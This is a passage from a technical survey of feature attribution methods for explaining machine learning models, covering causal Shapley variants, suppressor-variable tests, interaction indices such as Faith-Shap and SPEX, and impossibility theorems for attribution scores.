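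Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley (short for causal context Shapley), treats the feature it is scoring as observed and all the others as set by causal interventions. When S is the set of other features under consideration, the contribution of xⱼ is

E[ y | xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ y | do(S) ]

and the method averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. To see what this does to breakfast, imagine that doctors force the patient's glucose to 140 with a drip. The level no longer depends on breakfast or on diabetes, so finding out what the patient ate reveals nothing about diabetes, and breakfast scores 0.

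To score glucose, the method sets breakfast instead. Nothing else in the example causes breakfast, so setting it to 85 grams has the same effect on the probability as observing it, and glucose keeps its conditional score of 0.26. The information about breakfast still helps, but it now counts towards glucose, the feature it corrects.

Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley has the statistical association property unless associations happen to cancel out exactly. They do cancel in the product example, where the method correctly credits both features. However, the scores no longer satisfy completeness. The patient's two scores add up to 0.26, but the probability rose by only 0.06, from 0.15 to 0.21. The method also explains the outcome rather than a particular network, so it can't show which of two correlated features a network relies on.

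In a second artificial example, with body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar as features, conditional scores made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley reversed this. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements to predict the level of one protein from the levels of seven others. One of the seven, PKC, had a slightly positive association with the outcome. Its conditional scores were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley scores stayed slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the artificial examples because nobody knows the correct scores, and a change of sign can also come from a real interaction.

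### Causal order in Shapley values

Two earlier methods keep completeness and explain a given model. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use conditional filling-in but drop the symmetry axiom, so that some orders of revealing the features can count more than others:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i) ]

The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add to 1. In the main version, orders that place a known effect before its cause get a weight of zero. A root cause then gets credit for everything it indicates about its effects, while its effects get credit only for what they add.

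Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This looks like the formula that Janzing and colleagues used to defend marginal filling-in, but here the intervention changes the features in the real world, so anything those features affect changes too. If setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, season gets credit for the drop.

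The model f = 2·x1 from the previous section shows the difference. It ignores x2, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1. The scores below give x1 first and x2 second:

| What explains the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 1.6 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| x1 causes x2 | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
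| Something else causes both | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.2, 0.8 | 2, 0 |

The model and the data are the same in every row. If a score should reflect a feature's real effect on the output, including its effect through other features, then x2 should get credit only in the first row. No method can determine this from the model and the data alone. Causal Shapley values give x2 credit only in that row. Asymmetric values also give it credit when something else causes both features, because there is then no reason to prefer either order.

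Heskes and colleagues applied the methods to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both one day in October 2012 and one in December, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal scores also attributed part of the effect to the season, because 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric scores attributed most of the effect to the season. Heskes and colleagues think the best choice may depend on the context, and they call for user studies to test whether causal scores meet people's needs.

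Frye and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts high incomes from census data. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric score, because it helps predict features such as occupation, marital status and working hours. So even a rough causal order can reveal an indirect influence that ordinary scores spread over other features.

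However, asymmetric scores can be unstable. Heskes and colleagues consider a network whose output is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a score of 1/4. Adding a causal link of zero strength from the first feature to the second changes neither the data nor the network, but it changes the asymmetric scores to 0 and 1/2.

For the breakfast patient, the four methods that take account of dependence between features give the following scores, assuming a model that outputs the true probabilities:

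| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Causal | −0.26 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Causal Shapley values don't remove the false effect, as Martin and Haufe also found. The method measures effects on the model's output, and entering a larger breakfast lowers that output. Asymmetric values look sensible here, since once the breakfast is known, a reading of 140 raises the risk only a little. Martin and Haufe object to how these values handle chains of effects. If a disease causes inflammation and the inflammation causes fever, the required order puts inflammation first, and fever scores zero even though feverish patients are more likely to have the disease.

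### Tests with known answers

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested explanation methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels in which they knew which pixels were informative. A signal that differed between the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier can use the upper right to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left, so the pixels in the upper right are suppressors.

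They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them and compared more than a dozen methods. The main measure was how often a method scored an informative pixel above an uninformative one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Even when the signal was strong and the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME and permutation importance reached only about 0.6. Shapley values and LRP did moderately well, while Pattern and some related methods came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP scored the upper right, which had no signal, much higher than the lower left, which had the signal without the distractor.

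The ranking partly follows from how the test defines a correct answer. The test counts a pixel as informative if it is associated with the class, and Pattern measures almost exactly that. Two of the most successful methods also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, so their maps revealed little about individual decisions.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to neural networks, using 64 × 64 images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. There were four tasks:

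- telling the shapes apart when each has a fixed position and is added to the background
- doing the same when the shape multiplies the brightness of the background
- telling them apart at random positions and rotations
- deciding whether two shapes in the same image are both added to the background or both subtracted from it, as opposed to one of each.

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels are correlated, so a network can use pixels outside a shape as suppressors, to estimate and remove the noise inside it. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background and trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network, although the linear model could solve only the first task. They compared 16 explanation methods with four maps that did not depend on the network: two from edge detectors,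 one of random numbers and the image itself.

Most methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as expected from the argument about suppressors. No method was best overall. Methods related to Pattern did well in the first task but less well when the shapes moved. With smoothed noise, one edge detector that used no information about the network beat nearly all the explanation methods in the third and fourth tasks.

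That comparison needs some caution. Clark and colleagues point out that the shapes in the third task were unusually conspicuous, which makes edge detection easy. In the fourth task, no single pixel is associated with the class, so the correct answer comes from how they built the images, not from the statistical association property. The tests also can't measure how often suppressors distort explanations of real data, which Wilming and colleagues describe as hard to estimate.

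### Whether a suppressor deserves a score

Defenders of ordinary scores can reply that the model uses the suppressor, so giving it credit is faithful. In the two-feature example, removing x2 and retraining cuts accuracy from 100% to 69%, and a score of zero for x2 would hide this. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful, for instance when debugging a model. But they object that x1 and x2 are correlated and can't vary independently, so changing only one gives limited insight into how the model behaves in normal use.

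But features that usually vary together can stop doing so when something goes wrong. If the sensor for x2 breaks and always reports 0, the output for the example case is −2 instead of 1. An engineer needs to know that the model depends on this sensor, and the marginal score of 3 is a useful warning. A developer who wants to remove unnecessary inputs also needs to know that x2 isn't one of them. The defenders are right about questions like these, which concern the model itself.

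Haufe and colleagues are right when someone wants to learn about the outcome. A scientist looking for genes related to a disease, or a doctor checking whether a model relies on medically relevant signs, will probably take a high score to mean that the feature is related to the disease, which is false for a suppressor. An auditor needs both kinds of information. A score for sex can show that a hiring model uses the entry, but the auditor also needs to know how sex, the other features and job performance are related to tell whether the model favours one sex or removes a bias from another feature.

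As a practical compromise, Wilming and colleagues suggest reporting only features that both influence the model and are associated with the outcome. This would exclude suppressors without requiring a causal diagram, but it would also exclude features that matter only in combination, such as the two in the product example.

### Where the causal knowledge comes from

Frye and colleagues write that knowing the full causal model behind the data is "exceedingly rare" in machine learning, since datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features. Their method needs only a partial order, such as age before education. Causal Shapley values also require knowing whether features in the same group influence each other or share a hidden cause. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, users must supply this information themselves. If they get it wrong, they may not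 be able to detect the mistake from the data, because different causal diagrams can fit the same data equally well.

cc-Shapley needs the whole diagram and assumes that it leaves out no hidden common causes. Software can sometimes infer a diagram from data. Martin and Haufe did this for 3,000 randomly generated systems of eight features and an outcome, and causal interventions then removed the effect of collider bias in the cases where it was strongest. But all of these systems were linear with noise that wasn't normally distributed, which are the conditions under which their software can identify causes. In general, they say, finding a valid diagram often takes expert knowledge.

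Images are harder still, because each variable in a causal diagram must mean the same thing in every case, and a pixel doesn't. Martin and Haufe therefore tested cc-Shapley only on tables of numbers. Applying it to images would first require a way to turn pixels into variables with a fixed meaning.

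## The view that features must be explained together

Conditional filling-in and causal diagrams change how much credit each feature gets, but they still give one number per feature. Some decisions depend on a combination of features, which a list of separate numbers cannot show. Researchers who stress this problem want scores for pairs and larger sets of features, or a single score for each group of correlated features.

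### When separate scores hide the reason

Suppose two independent features each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. One model multiplies them, f = x1·x2, and another averages them, f = (x1 + x2)/2. At (1, 1), both models output 1, compared with a mean output of 0, and each feature gets a Shapley score of 0.5 in both models. But if x2 changes to −1, the first model outputs −1 and the second outputs 0.

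In the averaging model, each feature adds 0.5 whether it is revealed first or second. In the product, the first feature revealed adds nothing, because the other is still equally likely to be 1 or −1. The second then adds 1. The Shapley value averages 0 and 1, giving each feature 0.5. In Martin and Haufe's version of the product, where the features equal 0 or 1, the first feature does add something, because revealing that x1 is 1 raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5.

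A feature that decides the outcome can score zero. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) imagine a university that admits applicants when g + d − 2dg is above zero. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man would get 2 and be admitted. Yet her scores for gender and department are both zero, because each feature adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, and the score averages the two.

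Scores for individual features can also mislead when the features are correlated. Suppose x1 and x2 are the billing and delivery countries of online orders, coded as 1 or −1 for two equally common countries, and they agree in 90% of orders. A model that outputs x1·x2 gives 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, with an average of 0.8. For an order at (1, −1), the output is 1.8 below average and each feature gets a score of −0.9. Each value occurs in half of all orders, but only 5% of orders have this combination. A reader who takes the scores at face value would expect correcting one country to raise the output by 0.9, to −0.1, but it would actually rise to 1.

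Marginal and conditional filling-in both give −0.9 here, so switching between them doesn't help. This case is an exception to Sarpong and Commey's statement that the two methods always produce different Shapley values when features are dependent.

### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, writes a model's output as a sum of effects, with one for every subset of features:

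f(x) = f∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The first term is the baseline, the next ones are the effects of single features, and each pair effect is what two features add beyond their separate effects. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, calculate the effects from the smallest subsets upwards. For two features,

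f₁ = v({1}) − v(∅)

f₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

where v(S) is again the output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of a feature is its own effect plus an equal share of every joint effect it takes part in. For the online orders, the effects are as follows:

| | Match (1, 1), marginal | Match, conditional | Mismatch (1, −1), marginal | Mismatch, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
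| Average output | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effect of x1 alone | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Effect of x2 alone | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Pair effect | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley score of each feature | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Conditional filling-in assigns the whole −1.8 to the pair, which fits the idea that the mismatch drove the decision. Marginal filling-in assigns most of it to the single features, because fixing either one removes the 90% agreement and lowers the average output from 0.8 to 0. That effect of −0.8 is the same for matched and mismatched orders, so it doesn't reflect anything specific to this order.

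But Fumagalli and colleagues show that conditional pair effects can appear even when a model only adds its features and has no interaction. The earlier model 2·x1 ignores x2, but with a correlation of 0.8 and both features equal to 1, the single effects are 2 and 1.6 and the pair effect is −1.6. The negative number reflects the overlap between the features in the data. The dispute over filling-in therefore still applies when features are explained together.

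The definition Hooker proposed in 2007 handles both examples well. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) gives its condition, under which the pair effect of two features must average zero over either feature, with each combination weighted by how often it occurs. The mismatch then gets the full −1.8, and 2·x1 gets no pair effect. The definition is difficult to calculate because it requires the joint distribution of the features, and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes the calculation as a constrained optimisation problem. There are also alternatives to Hooker's definition. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) reports many ways of extending the method to dependent features and adds another.

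Functional ANOVA can also describe a whole model. If the features are independent, the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the output, so an analyst can calculate what percentage of that variance comes from interactions between pairs of features. The variances generally don't add up this way when features are correlated.

### Interaction indices

With more than a few features, functional ANOVA produces too many effects to read. An interaction index summarises them as scores for single features, pairs and perhaps triples. The Shapley interaction index for a pair starts with how much more the two features add together than separately, given a set T of other known features:

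Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

It then averages this over all sets T that leave out i and j:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

A positive score means that the features add more together than separately, and a negative one that their contributions overlap.

In the loan example used to introduce Shapley values, income and debt have a pair score of 0.15. Their Shapley scores of 0.225 and 0.375 already include it, so the three numbers add up to 0.75 instead of 0.60. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) proposes an index that restores completeness. In this example, it gives income 0.15, debt 0.30 and the pair 0.15.

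Faith-Shap extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. The user chooses a maximum size ℓ for the sets, and the method finds the scores E that minimise

Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ E(T) ]²

The outer sum runs over all subsets S, and the inner sum over the subsets T of S with at most ℓ features. The weights μ are the same as in KernelSHAP, so with ℓ = 1 the result is the ordinary Shapley value. A related index, Faith-Banzhaf, weights all subsets equally and does not satisfy completeness.

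The four Shapley axioms no longer single out one answer when the scores cover pairs, so each proposal adds a further requirement. Tsai and colleagues illustrate the consequences with 11 people who can work on a task. A lone worker earns nothing. A larger group earns 1 per member, minus p for each pair in the group, because any two people might fail to cooperate. With p = 0.1, all 11 together earn 5.5, and three indices disagree even about the sign of a pair's score:

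| Index | Score of each person | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

Tsai and colleagues consider scores near 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair natural. The Shapley–Taylor index bases each person's score on what they earn alone, which is nothing, so the pairs' scores must add up to the whole 5.5. With p = 0.2, the index gives every person and pair zero, although a group of five would earn 3. The example makes a good case for Faith-Shap when larger groups matter most. Someone who cares mainly about what happens when few features are known could reasonably give more weight to what a person earns alone.

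### Shapley residuals

A more modest remedy keeps the single scores and attaches a warning to those that hide an interaction. Kumar and colleagues compare two models at (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero:

f = x1 + x2 + x3

g = x1 + 2·x2·x3

Every feature scores 1 in both models. But raising x2 by 1 raises f by 1 and g by 2.

To detect the difference, they treat each subset of features as a corner of a many-dimensional cube, with an edge wherever adding one feature turns one subset into another. The vector ∇ᵢv lists what feature i adds along each of its own edges and is zero on all the others. The method then finds the function vᵢ on the corners whose differences along the edges, ∇vᵢ, come closest to that vector. The total rise in vᵢ from no features to all of them is the feature's Shapley value, and the part that doesn't fit is its Shapley residual:

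rᵢ = ∇ᵢv − ∇vᵢ

The residual is zero only if the feature adds the same amount to every subset. All three residuals are zero in f, but only the residual for x1 is zero in g. The residual of the set {x2, x3} is the sum of its members' residuals. This sum is zero in g, so x2 and x3 interact only with each other.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. In one case, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, knowing only the light raised the probability from 0.24 to 0.40. Once the hour was known, adding the light lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01. These changes of +0.16 and −0.24 average to a score of only −0.04 for light, but its large residual is a reason not to call it unimportant.

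Residuals come from interactions in the model with marginal filling-in, but with conditional filling-in they can also come from correlation, even if the model only adds its features. The calculation uses every subset of features, which limits it to 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that users may find residuals as hard to interpret as Shapley values.

### Scores for groups of features

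Another approach is to reveal and hide correlated features together, as if they were one feature. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish the joint effect of a group, which includes everything its members contribute, from an interaction effect, which leaves out their separate contributions. In the mismatch example, the joint effect of the two countries is −1.8 under either filling-in rule. For the model 2·x1, the joint effect of x1 and x2 is 2 under either rule, so there is no need to decide whether x2 deserves credit. The rules can still give different results if the group is correlated with features outside it.

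Scoring features in groups suits images, where a single pixel means little by itself. But as with large patches in occlusion, a group's score doesn't show which of its features the model used.

The choice of groups also affects the scores of features outside them. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, x1, x2 and x3, each equal to 1 or −1. When all three equal 1, each has a Shapley score of one third. If an analyst groups x1 with x2, the group scores one half and x3's score rises to one half, although neither the model nor the data has changed.

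Correlations don't always divide features into clear groups either. Gnasso advised grouping features with a correlation of about 0.9 or higher. But if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. The analyst then has to separate a pair that meets the threshold or group A and C even though they don't.

### SPEX

The number of possible combinations is a serious obstacle to explaining language models. A 1,000-word review contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that existing interaction indices only work for inputs of up to about 20 features, and propose an algorithm that searches for the important combinations without trying them all. Their main example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and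 "fails", whereas SPEX identifies the double negative as a pair.

SPEX explains one output at a time:

1. Replace different sets of words with a placeholder and record the model's output for each version. For a review, this could be the model's score for "positive". For a written answer, it is how readily the model still produces its original answer.
2. Treat these outputs as a sum of terms, one for each set of words k:

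   f(m) = Σ (−1)^c × F(k)

Here m is a masked version of the text, c is the number of words in k that m keeps, and F(k) is the size of the term. This is a form of Fourier transform. SPEX assumes that nearly all the terms are close to zero and that the large ones involve few words.
3. Choose the masks so that the terms fall into a limited number of bins. Because large terms are rare, many bins contain only one large term. Repeating the measurements with systematically altered masks flips that term's sign in a pattern that identifies its words. A decoder from digital communications can read the pattern even when smaller terms add noise.
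4. Subtract each identified term from the other bins that contain it, and repeat, since the subtraction can expose further terms.

At the setting Kang and colleagues used for their main results, this takes 21,504 runs of the model for a text of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992 words. The number of runs is high even for short texts but grows slowly with length.

They tested SPEX on movie reviews and on two sets of reading questions, HotpotQA and DROP, which require combining several facts. Each explanation had to predict the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per text. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. The Faith-Shap column shows results for the version with the largest sets of features they could run.

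| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.82 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | too slow |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | too slow |

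LIME is a fairer comparison than Shapley values, which are designed to add up to the output, not to predict it under random masks. SPEX beats LIME throughout, but by less on the longest inputs. On short inputs, trying every combination can work as well as SPEX or better. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a Faith-Banzhaf index covering all triples reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. A random mask hides about half of a text, so the test measures how well explanations predict the model's behaviour on badly damaged text, which may differ from its behaviour on real sentences. Marginal filling-in has the same problem because it also produces unrealistic inputs.

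Kang and colleagues used SPEX to study a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that involved "pulling" and "lever" as well as both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

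A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, a remark about not having stretched before pulling the lever. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is better evidence than a plausible reading of the scores because it tests a prediction by changing the text, but it comes from only one puzzle.

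SPEX also works on images. In a photograph that a model described as a dog playing with a basketball, the regions showing the dog and the ball contributed more together than separately, while the contributions of different parts of the dog overlapped. Kang and colleagues infer that the model understands how the dog and the ball relate. The scores show only that the two regions had a greater effect together, which might be because the dog makes the ball easier to recognise.

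### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number about tenfold by using the fact that when a set of words has a large term, the smaller sets within it usually do too. In samples from a review task and an image-captioning task, they took the sets with the largest terms and removed one word or image patch at a time from each. On average, over 80% of the resulting sets also had terms among the largest.

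ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains boosted decision trees to predict its outputs, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then calculates the Fourier terms of these trees, which stand in for the language model, and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to predict the outputs almost as well as the full set. ProxySPEX produced equally accurate explanations about three times as fast as SPEX with a small language model and five times as fast with a larger image-and-text model. It also predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a Lasso that scored features only individually.

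Trees choose one split at a time, so they are good at finding combinations whose members also matter separately. They struggle with the product of two ±1 features, because neither feature improves the prediction until the tree has split on the other. Butler and colleagues confirmed this kind of weakness in a simulation with large interactions among five features and no effects for smaller sets. ProxySPEX can therefore miss the kind of combination that provides the strongest argument against single scores, although the 80% figure suggests that such combinations are uncommon in the two tasks studied.

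The same method can score parts of a model instead of words. Butler and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the components that combine information from different words. They studied three layers at a time, which together contain 96 heads, switching off 5,000 random sets of heads and measuring accuracy on history questions. They then permanently removed some heads, and the model did better on new questions when they chose those heads with ProxySPEX than when they used single-head scores. The test had only 111 new questions, but it shows that interactions can help people choose which heads to remove, even if nobody reads the interactions themselves.

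*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of ProxySPEX. The time ProxySPEX needs to calculate the Fourier terms can grow as 4ᵈ for trees of depth d, and its scores describe the trees even where they differ from the original model. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction scores directly from the trees in far less time. It can also estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method.

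The correction becomes unreliable for larger sets. To score sets of up to k features out of n, the number of model runs should be well above nᵏ⁻¹. With 100 features, that threshold is 100 runs for pairs and 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

### Explanations too long to read

Faster algorithms don't make the results easier to understand. SPEX's explanations contained an average of 370 terms for reviews of only 8 to 15 words. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, they contained 82, fewer than if every word had its own score. But each term can involve several words, and a reader has to combine all the terms that contain a word to work out its role. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are slow or difficult to interpret and call for better ways to display them.

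Showing only the strongest few interactions makes the list readable but leaves out part of what the model computes. The alternative is to limit which interactions the model can contain. Generalized additive models contain only single-feature effects, and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* describes a variant, GA²M, that adds selected pairs. A bank could display every effect in such a model as a curve or a small map, but it would have to use that model for its decisions, since the curves and maps wouldn't explain a neural network it already uses.

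## The view that single-factor explanations should not be relied on

Some researchers think people should stop relying on feature scores rather than try to repair them with joint scores, causal diagrams or better filling-in. They have a mathematical argument that the most popular scores can be useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes. They also cite a theorem on the limits of ranking strongly correlated features. Haufe and colleagues document another problem they cite, which is that scores give credit to suppressors even in linear models. Salience maps can be unstable too. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, found that maps from retrained copies of a network had a correlation of only 0.52.

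### Same score, opposite effect

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that satisfy two requirements, completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if it were the only one. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with marginal filling-in satisfy both requirements.

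Suppose an applicant earns $30,000, and the baseline is a population in which half the people earn $30,000 and half earn $60,000. Two models use only income:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at $25,000 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Output at $30,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Output at $35,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Output at $60,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average output in the population | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score of income | 0.10 | 0.10 |

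A small raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B, but income gets the same score in both. When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the model's output minus its average output, and the average depends on the model's output at $60,000. If both models gave 0.70 there, both scores would be −0.10, even though neither model would have changed near $30,000.

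The general proof uses the same method. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with both by adjusting its output outside that neighbourhood. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because the model can be a sum of one-feature functions.

Now suppose someone uses the scores to judge whether the output rises or falls with income. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct verdict among all the models that rise, and sensitivity the lowest among all those that fall. The theorem is

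specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives the right verdict with probability 0.5 for model A and 0.5 for model B, a total of 1. No way of reading the scores can beat that total, because the two models have the same scores and so get the same verdict, which can't be right for both.

The theorem assumes that features vary continuously and that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood. The possible models must also include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The proof doesn't cover conditional filling-in, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which don't meet both of the theorem's requirements for explanation methods. The gradient reliably detects the effect of a small enough change.

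The result affects two common tasks: advising people whether to raise or lower a feature, and looking for shortcuts by testing whether the output responds to something like a watermark on an X-ray. A score at or near zero doesn't generally establish that a feature has no effect on the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

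### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores fail. Bilodeau and colleagues first looked at a simple family of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score at x = 1 contradicted the direction of the effect in a quarter to half of the models.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changing only the random starting point. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. To find the true effect of a feature, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range, kept the other features fixed and recorded the outputs. They compared these effects with the scores for 20 test cases per dataset.

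Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing.

The image results are weaker evidence than the results on tables, because the test changed one pixel at a time and a network can usually get the same information from neighbouring pixels. The software also computed Shapley values for images by hiding groups of pixels, so changing single pixels is a harsh test of them. The tests on tables favour methods designed for small changes, but people do use Shapley values to advise on such changes, so the poor results are a reason for caution about that use.

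### Changing the input and running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, change it and see what happens to the output. They calculate how many runs this takes for the shortcut task. Suppose a change of up to δ in the feature might change the output by ε or more, and the output can't change faster than L per unit. With n random changes, the probability of detecting a real effect is

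1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect an effect with a probability of 92%. Ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, take about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

The calculation also depends on knowing L, which few users do. If the output could change ten times as fast, a single feature would need 57 runs to reach 90%. Changing one feature alone can still produce an unrealistic input when features are correlated, although small changes make this less likely.

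### Advice that works can't always be stable

A refused applicant needs advice that works, and two applicants with almost identical records should presumably get similar advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can guarantee both for every model. The paper treats attribution scores as a direction in which to change the features. A method is "recourse sensitive" if following this direction leads to a sufficient improvement whenever the person can achieve one. It is robust if a small change in the features never makes the scores jump.

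The proof idea needs only one feature and the model f(x) = x². Suppose people can change x by at most 1 and need to raise the output by at least 0.5. Below x = −0.25, only moving left works, so the score must be negative. Above x = 0.25, only moving right works, so the score must be positive. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero doesn't show which way to move, even though anyone at that point could succeed by moving either way.

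Fokkema and colleagues also describe a website that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. They based the example on van Erven's trouble getting a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. For one rejected picture, LIME, Shapley values, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave flat maps, although a darker background would have got the picture accepted.

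The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, which give the applicant a similar input that would get a better decision. These always provide recourse when it exists, but a small change in the applicant's input can abruptly change the suggestion. Some models allow both recourse and stability, including linear classifiers, where there is always a single nearest acceptable input. Fokkema and colleagues would put advice that works ahead of stability, and they suggest listing all the directions that work. The website could then tell people to make the background either lighter or darker. This theorem is less damaging to feature scores than the first, because it allows scores that give good advice but occasionally change abruptly.

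### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for replacing black boxes, which are models too complicated or secret for anyone to follow. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

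An explanation can match a model's predictions without reflecting how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A second model that uses race could reproduce many of its predictions, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the first model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded from a linear model that COMPAS, a risk score with a secret formula, depends on race.

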